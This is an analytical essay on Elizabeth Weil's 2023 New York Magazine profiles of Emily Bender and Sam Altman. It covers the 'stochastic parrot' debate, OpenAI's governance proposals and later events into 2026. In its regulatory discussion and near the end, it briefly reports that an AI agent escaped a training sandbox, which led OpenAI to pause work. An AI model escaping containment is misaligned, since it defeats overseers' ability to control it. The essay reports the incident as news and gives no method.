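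Weil at first treats the man's point fairly, noting that ecologists and animal advocates say similar things, but then she turns against it. At dinner in San Francisco, a friend from the tech industry asks why a machine with as many receptors as a brain would be any less special. Weil argues that this line of thought isn't humble and will end with some people becoming "a superspecies". The philosopher Judith Butler told her that the dream of perfecting humans through AI is a fascist idea. Nobody in the article responds to Butler, and the friend at dinner hadn't mentioned perfecting humans.

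Weil quoted the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called programs that pass as human "counterfeit people" and compared them with counterfeit money, which states have executed people for making. He wanted the companies that make these programs held strictly liable, so that a victim would not have to prove carelessness. He added that artificial people have less at stake than real ones because they are "sort of immortal".

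By the end of the article, Weil has adopted a stronger version of this view. She writes that a society that can't tell counterfeit people from real ones "will soon be no society at all." She offers no evidence for this, and Dennett's comparison doesn't support it. Counterfeit money is as old as money, and most currencies survive because governments punish forgers and shops check banknotes. This is a good argument for labeling chatbots and suing their makers, but it gives little reason to expect society to collapse.

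Weil also compares AI to climate change, the subject of her previous job, and finds the echoes "unmistakable". In both cases, she argues, people knew the danger decades ago and carried on, pushed by capitalism and a powerful few. Her early warning about AI comes from Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the first chatbot, ELIZA, in 1966 and later wrote a book against treating people as machines. The commercial pressure is similar, but climate scientists agreed on a mechanism and could measure it, whereas the experts in Weil's article disagree about what a language model is and what harm it will do.

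Weil's interview with Blake Lemoine is the strangest and least fair scene in the profile. Google fired Lemoine in 2022 after he claimed that its language model LaMDA was sentient. Over tea, he asked Weil to imagine a sex doll shaped like the actress Carrie Fisher with a chatbot inside. He asked whether sex with the doll would be rape if it said no. Weil asked what happens if it isn't rape and people get used to it. Lemoine said this was one of the most important points. If nobody can tell the difference, he said, people will learn to treat things that seem like persons as if they were not persons.

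That is very close to Weil's own fear, and she says so at the time. But in her last sentence she brings Lemoine back as one of the "grown men, sipping tea" who pose thought experiments about raping dolls and think "that maybe you are one too." The ending works as writing because it puts the reader in the doll's place, but it misrepresents Lemoine, who had said nothing of the kind. The Language Hat commenter who criticized the octopus story also thought Weil made him look like a creep for an argument Bender would probably accept.

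Weil focuses mostly on risks of deception and power. She covers machines that pass for people, biased training data, companies that employ or fund most of the experts, and workers who earn about $2 an hour to label horrific material. She mentions job losses only in two sarcastic exclamations. She barely touches the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI, quoting Altman's remark that the worst case is "lights out for all of us" and Bender's reference to "the Terminator fantasy version" of a chatbot's threats. She quotes nobody who studies that danger.

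### Reception

Bender was happy with the profile. On March 10, 2023, she criticized an op-ed on chatbots by Noam Chomsky, told her followers to read Weil's article instead, and thanked Weil for her reporting. Bender's *Media* page still lists the profile.

The blogger Language Hat wrote that Bender "says the things that need to be said", and wanted to stand up and cheer at her defense of human dignity. The commenters were less enthusiastic, and one suspected that the magazine might care more about getting Bender's earrings right than her arguments. (She wore octopus earrings in Toronto.) Another blogger recommended the article but thought "stochastic parrot" was brilliant rhetoric but a misleading description. He noticed the mistake about distributional semantics and doubted that Manning had ever claimed the term. He thought meaning requires both the relations among words, which Manning stresses,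 and the speaker's intention, which Bender stresses.

### Unfamiliar problems since 2023

When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice, but this proves little because the internet is full of advice about bears. New problems are a better test, and by late 2026 models were solving very hard ones. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis had been open since 1859. He released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the next day Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*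 (November 2026). When the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) introduced *ARC-AGI-3*, a reasoning test that people could solve, leading models scored under 1 percent. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Weil's version of the octopus story has failed as a guide to what chatbots "can and cannot do", but it is harder to say whether the theory behind it has failed. Bender and Koller wrote about systems trained only to predict text. Today's models also learn from images, human ratings and the results of their own actions, and even ChatGPT in 2023 had learned from human ratings. Bender and Koller had already conceded that a model might learn some meaning from additions like these. They allowed, for example, that computer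 code packaged with tests of whether it works gives a learner "partial grounding", and a program that checks proofs plausibly does the same for mathematics.

Their theory is also compatible with almost any success. They suggested that if a model trained only on text learned to translate accurately, translation might not require understanding. Someone who reasons this way can say the same about proofs. The results show that a system can be very useful on new problems whether or not it understands in Bender's sense, but they do little to settle the dispute about the word "meaning".

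Bender has not softened her view. In a November 2024 talk, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared using a model to asking a Magic 8 Ball, according to *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* in The Student Life. She may mean that nothing in text prediction is designed to track truth. But chance in the literal sense can't explain how a model produces a long proof in which every step is correct.

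In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call language models "synthetic text extruding machines" and argue that "artificial intelligence" is a sales term that does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. Gleick notes that they wrote the book to warn the public, not to continue the technical argument. Bender told National Geographic that when companies say AI, they mean "venture capitalists, please give us money", a remark that Tech Policy Lab repeated in *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026). In February 2026, she returned to the theme of her Toronto lecture in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026) and urged humanities scholars to resist calls to use AI in their teaching and research.

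## The profile of Sam Altman, September 2023

Weil quoted Sam Altman only from his public statements in the Bender profile, but she met him for her next one. New York Magazine published *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* on September 25, 2023, ten months after ChatGPT came out. Weil asks how far people should trust a man who "appears to be controlling how AI will enter our world", and concludes that they shouldn't trust him very far. She is convincing about Altman's ambition and vagueness but weaker on OpenAI's history, and she missed the people inside the company who had come to distrust him.

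### Kornfield and the August interview

The article opens in spring 2023 at Wisdom 2.0, a San Francisco event about mindfulness and technology. Altman shares the stage with Jack Kornfield, a 78-year-old Buddhist teacher who has meditated with him and tells the audience that Altman "has a pure heart". The moderator asks how Altman will decide which values to give his AI. Altman suggests bringing together as much of humanity as possible to agree on them. The audience goes quiet, and gets quieter when he then suggests that Kornfield write ten pages.

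The scene works because the two ideas are close to opposites, with everybody deciding in one and a friend of Altman's deciding in the other. Neither explains what happens when people disagree.

Weil interviewed Altman in late August in a soundproof room at OpenAI. She found him likable, and calmer and goofier than she expected, but he had given interviews all summer and told her little that was new. He described the previous day, when he had worked on the question of whose values an AI should follow, had lunch with the mayor and gone to bed at 8:45. He also told her that a listener had arrived at the Kornfield event nervous that OpenAI would choose those values, and had left more nervous because the world would. Most of what readers learn about his thinking comes from his blog, his tweets, podcasts and a 2016 profile in The New Yorker. Weil describes only one interview with Altman, whereas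 she had interviewed Max Harris, the subject of her Ghost Ship article, 10 or 12 times.

She also barely explains what he is trying to build. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a person. Altman calls it "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a co-worker", which Weil quotes as an example of his tone-deafness. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so a company could meet Altman's definition well before the charter's.

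### The career narrative and OpenAI's founding

Weil presents Altman's career as a series of growing ambitions. He left Stanford to build Loopt, an app for locating friends, and sold it in 2012 for $43.4 million, which even he didn't consider a success. In 2014 he became president of Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups and received about 40,000 applications a year. By 2023 he had also put $375 million into nuclear fusion and $180 million into extending human life, and had raised $115 million for Worldcoin, which scans people's irises to tell humans from machines. Jathan Sadowski, a technology writer and podcaster, told Weil that this was an "imperialist approach." He said Altman sees himself as a superhuman who will both create the thing that destroys people and save them from it.

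Weil's account of why Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 is less reliable. She writes that he was deep in effective altruism, which she says "justified making piles of money by almost any means necessary" and imagined humans merging with machines. Effective altruists try to work out from evidence how to do the most good with their money and careers. Some take highly paid jobs so that they can give more away, and prosecutors had recently charged the movement's most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, with fraud. But the movement's main career advisers warned against doing harmful work for money, and many of its donations went to present-day causes such as preventing malaria. The merging of humans and machines was a theme of Altman's own blog, not a doctrine of the movement. Weil cites nothing to show that he belonged to the movement, and in 2023 he called it "incredibly flawed".

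Weil also conflates events from different years of OpenAI's history. OpenAI promised openness in 2015, but its promise to assist a safety-conscious rival that was close to AGI, instead of competing with it, comes from its 2018 charter. She is wrong to call openness an effective altruist value. People in and around the movement worried that publishing everything would give dangerous technology to anyone who wanted it.

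Her account of the money is better. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, capped its investors' profits at 100 times their stake and raised a billion dollars from Microsoft. A friend of Altman's told Weil that nobody in tech would object, and mocked the idea of Elon Musk, another co-founder, saying "Naughty Sam". Musk later sued, claiming that OpenAI had betrayed its mission as a charity (Bloomberg, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, 2026). A jury rejected his $150 billion suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

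### Oppenheimer

Altman had made the headline's comparison to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, before Weil did. He had pointed out to reporters that he and Oppenheimer shared a birthday, and he had paraphrased Oppenheimer to The New York Times: "Technology happens because it's possible." In the summer of 2023 he asked his Twitter followers whether to see *Barbie* or *Oppenheimer*, and 83 percent chose *Oppenheimer*. The next day he complained that the film would not inspire children to become physicists.

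Weil doesn't believe Altman was surprised, because anyone who had compared himself with Oppenheimer for years would know that the man spent much of his later life in shame and regret. She suggests that Altman wants Oppenheimer's importance, and his sense that the technology was inevitable, without the guilt.

That is a sharp reading, but Weil leaves out the part of Oppenheimer's life that fits Altman best. In 1946 Oppenheimer was the leading scientific author of a plan for an international authority to control the dangerous parts of atomic work. The Soviet Union rejected the version that the United States took to the United Nations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons, was founded in 1957 and was much weaker than the authority Oppenheimer had proposed. In 2023 Altman was asking for something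 like the IAEA, so the comparison is more favorable to him than Weil allows, though it also suggests that such proposals tend to be rejected or weakened.

### The atomic agency and its critics

Weil says Altman was specific about wanting an agency but vague about the danger. She doesn't describe the proposal, which he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had set out that May in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They used "superintelligence" to mean systems far more capable than even AGI. They proposed an international authority that would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits, test whether the project met safety standards, and restrict how widely a company could deploy it. They hoped that computing power and electricity use would be traceable, much as uranium is hard to hide. They also suggested that developers might agree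 to limit how much AI capability grows each year.

Sadowski thinks the request was cynical. He told Weil that Altman asks for a specialized agency "knowing damn well that that agency will never get created", and that if governments do create one, Altman will already have shaped it. Sadowski counts both outcomes against Altman and gives no evidence of what Altman knew. The best reply is that OpenAI proposed steps that could begin before the agency existed. Companies could adopt parts of the rules voluntarily, and then individual countries could enforce them.

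But the proposal partly supports Sadowski. OpenAI wanted no licenses or audits for models below a high threshold, and it compared the risks of existing systems to those of other internet technologies. The inspections Altman wanted would not have applied to the ChatGPT of 2023.

No such agency exists three years later. Altman asked for one again at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to The Standard's *OpenAIs Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation*. Brookings (2026) noted after the summit that the US government opposes formal global structures for governing AI, though it may accept voluntary cooperation. Sadowski's prediction has held up so far, but US opposition explains the lack of an agency at least as well as bad faith on Altman's part does.

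Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who evaluates the safety of drones and nuclear power plants, had a more technical objection. She told Weil that reducing a technology's risks requires first defining precisely what it can do, and Altman only says in general terms that AI might annihilate the world. She is right about that, since OpenAI's proposal lists the agency's powers in some detail but doesn't describe any catastrophe. A defender could answer that developers often find out what a general-purpose model can do only after training it, so testing has to come before a precise list of dangers.

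Khlaaf also thinks that a new agency is unnecessary, and that copyright law should deal with models trained on copyrighted work and aviation regulators with AI in aircraft. This makes sense for harms from using AI for a particular job, but some problems arise before anyone uses the model. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for training. It's hard to see which existing regulator would have been responsible for that.

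Khlaaf's last argument is about harms that already exist. If a company can't stop its system from discriminating against Black people, she asked, "how are you going to stop it from destroying humanity?" These are different technical problems, and a company could plausibly solve only one of them. Khlaaf may also overstate how well engineers know how to remove bias. But as an argument about trust, hers is the best in the article, because a company that neglects measurable harms gives people little reason to rely on it for harms it can't measure.

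### Creative work and a tweet about epsilon

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal and a former Google employee, told Weil that AI companies are claiming the creative work of millions or billions of people and using it to build systems that undermine those people's livelihoods. She also condemned the use of badly treated Kenyan workers to keep the systems' output polite.

AI companies usually reply that a model learns from books much as a writer does, and that copyright protects particular expression, not ideas or style. This is a serious legal argument, but it doesn't fully address Whittaker's point. A writer who learns from a novelist can't produce cheap text for millions of customers at once. Neither the comparison to a writer nor copyright law settles who should get the money.

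When Weil introduces the lawsuits, she writes that OpenAI "allegedly" trained on stolen work. Later, though nothing in between proves the allegation, she writes in her own voice that Altman builds his software "through stolen data".

Altman, who had already called himself a stochastic parrot, tweeted that summer that everything "creative" is a remix of earlier things, "plus epsilon and times the quality of the feedback loop" and how many iterations it goes through. Epsilon is the usual mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. He added that people try to maximize epsilon when they should maximize the other two. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Weil that he had read the tweet repeatedly and couldn't tell which of these it meant:

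$$C = R + \varepsilon Q N \qquad \text{or} \qquad C = (R + \varepsilon)\,Q N$$

Here $C$ is the creative work, $R$ the remix, $Q$ the quality of the feedback and $N$ the number of iterations. The advice in the tweet helps to decide between the two formulas. In the first, raising $\varepsilon$, $Q$ or $N$ by 10 percent has the same effect, so there is no reason to prefer raising $Q$ or $N$ over $\varepsilon$. In the second, if $\varepsilon$ is tiny compared with $R$, raising it by 10 percent changes almost nothing, while raising $Q$ or $N$ by 10 percent raises the result by 10 percent.

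Altman therefore probably meant the second, which makes his tweet ordinary start-up advice to begin with what exists, try many versions and listen to the response. Giansiracusa still has a point, since nobody can measure these quantities and the notation makes a hunch look like a result. Weil goes further. She brings in "mathiness", the economist Paul Romer's word for mathematical language that misleads, and says Altman was arguing that creativity doesn't really exist. But the tweet leaves room for something new, even if it is only an epsilon.

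### Who speaks, and who does not

Five named people criticize Altman or his industry to Weil. The fifth is Malcolm Harris, who wrote a history of Palo Alto and compares Altman to a child in an adult's body. The named people who praise Altman are Kornfield on stage, the Y Combinator founder Paul Graham in old remarks, and the designer Diane von Furstenberg in a 2021 quotation. Altman's brother Jack mostly says that he was better than Sam at water polo. None of them answers the critics, and neither does Altman. He corrects only one thing in his portrait, saying that he does not want to be the world's first trillionaire. Including even one defender of his policy proposals would have made the article fairer and the critics' arguments easier to judge.

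At least six other people speak anonymously. Weil explains that almost everybody in tech she interviewed feared Altman's power, which is believable because he had run Silicon Valley's best-known start-up program and invested widely. That fear justifies protecting a former colleague who says that "amorality" sometimes distinguishes a winning chief executive. It is a weaker justification for printing a venture capitalist's remark that Altman is smart "for a flyover-state community college", from which readers learn only that someone dislikes him. A Black entrepreneur gives a powerful account of 15 years spent trying to enter tech's white male elite, but the entrepreneur's complaint is about "Elon and Peter and all of their pals". Here Weil uses Altman to represent a whole industry instead of examining his own conduct.

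Weil included Altman's estranged sister, Annie, because she thinks families have the same power differences as the wider world, and because Altman's public story often included his brothers but not Annie. The family told Weil, "We love Annie and will continue our best efforts to support and protect her." Annie later sued Altman, accusing him of sexual abuse more than two decades ago, which he denies. A federal judge dismissed the suit on October 20, 2026, because Annie had not complied with a court requirement, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Sam Altman’s sister’s sexual abuse lawsuit* (2026). The judge did not decide whether the accusation was true.

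In her closing portrait, Weil returns to the promise Altman made beside Kornfield. In Munich, on a world tour, he asked an audience whether OpenAI should release its next model, GPT-5, for anyone to use and modify. The crowd shouted yes. "Whoa, we're definitely not going to do that," he said, "but that's interesting to know." This is the best evidence in the article against his talk of letting humanity decide. Weil doesn't mention a decent reason for refusing, which is that a company can't recall a model once it has released it. Even so, Altman had asked the audience for its view and then rejected it.

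Weil calls Altman "the imperialist cloaked in nice". She also humanizes him, reporting that he treasures the mezuzah his grandfather carried and sometimes laughs so hard that he has to lie down. She ends with his remark that his public persona is "only a tangential match to me", an honest ending for a profile based on one interview and many public statements.

### What happened next

Other journalists used the profile mainly for biographical details. Pringle (2023) based the headline *Even OpenAI's Sam Altman is startled by how powerful he's become* on Altman's comment that he couldn't imagine this happening to him. Weil had presented the same comment as an "aw-shucks" performance. In November, Fortune (2023) cited *New York* magazine's news site for details about Altman's ranch and house.

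Fortune explained who Altman was because OpenAI's board had just dismissed him. On November 17, less than eight weeks after the profile appeared, the directors said he had not been consistently candid with them. He was back as chief executive within a week. Two of the directors who removed him had ties to effective altruism, which makes Weil's description of him as a product of that movement seem even odder.

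Weil had asked the right question, mostly of outsiders. Her article mentions Sutskever only in a list of OpenAI's founders, but that same fall he was sending secret memos about Altman to fellow board members. Two books published in 2025, Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, gave inside accounts of Altman's dismissal. Hao's central metaphor for the AI industry was empire, which Sadowski had earlier applied to Altman.

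In 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation of Sam Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. In the memos, colleagues alleged a pattern of misleading statements and evasiveness, particularly about safety and governance, according to a summary in The Trichordist's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*. Some of those colleagues had fought Altman for control of the company, but their allegations are still much better evidence about whether he can be trusted than his tweets or his taste in films.

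Altman's position on slowing down AI has changed too. He told the Wisdom 2.0 audience that he would slow the AI revolution as much as he could, but that it would be a lie to say anyone could stop it. In September 2026 he told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing its development, potentially alongside other labs, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). Later that month he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week or so since calling for a slower pace. The day before Altman spoke, President Trump had told the UN that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI.

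On November 30 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence can exceed human abilities. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control in building it, whereas in 2023 they had stressed how risky and difficult it would be to stop. Landymore (2026) was unimpressed, joking in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman was well placed to act on his own worry. OpenAI answers that a cautious lab falls behind unless its rivals accept the same rules, and says its September pause hurt its competitive position.

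The new proposal comes somewhat closer to the precision Khlaaf wanted. It would track progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). But perplexity doesn't measure whether a model can design a virus or escape from a sandbox. OpenAI says the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The 2023 proposal included an inspector, but Constantin notes that the new one doesn't specify who would check that labs obey the limit, where it should be set or what would happen to a lab that broke it.
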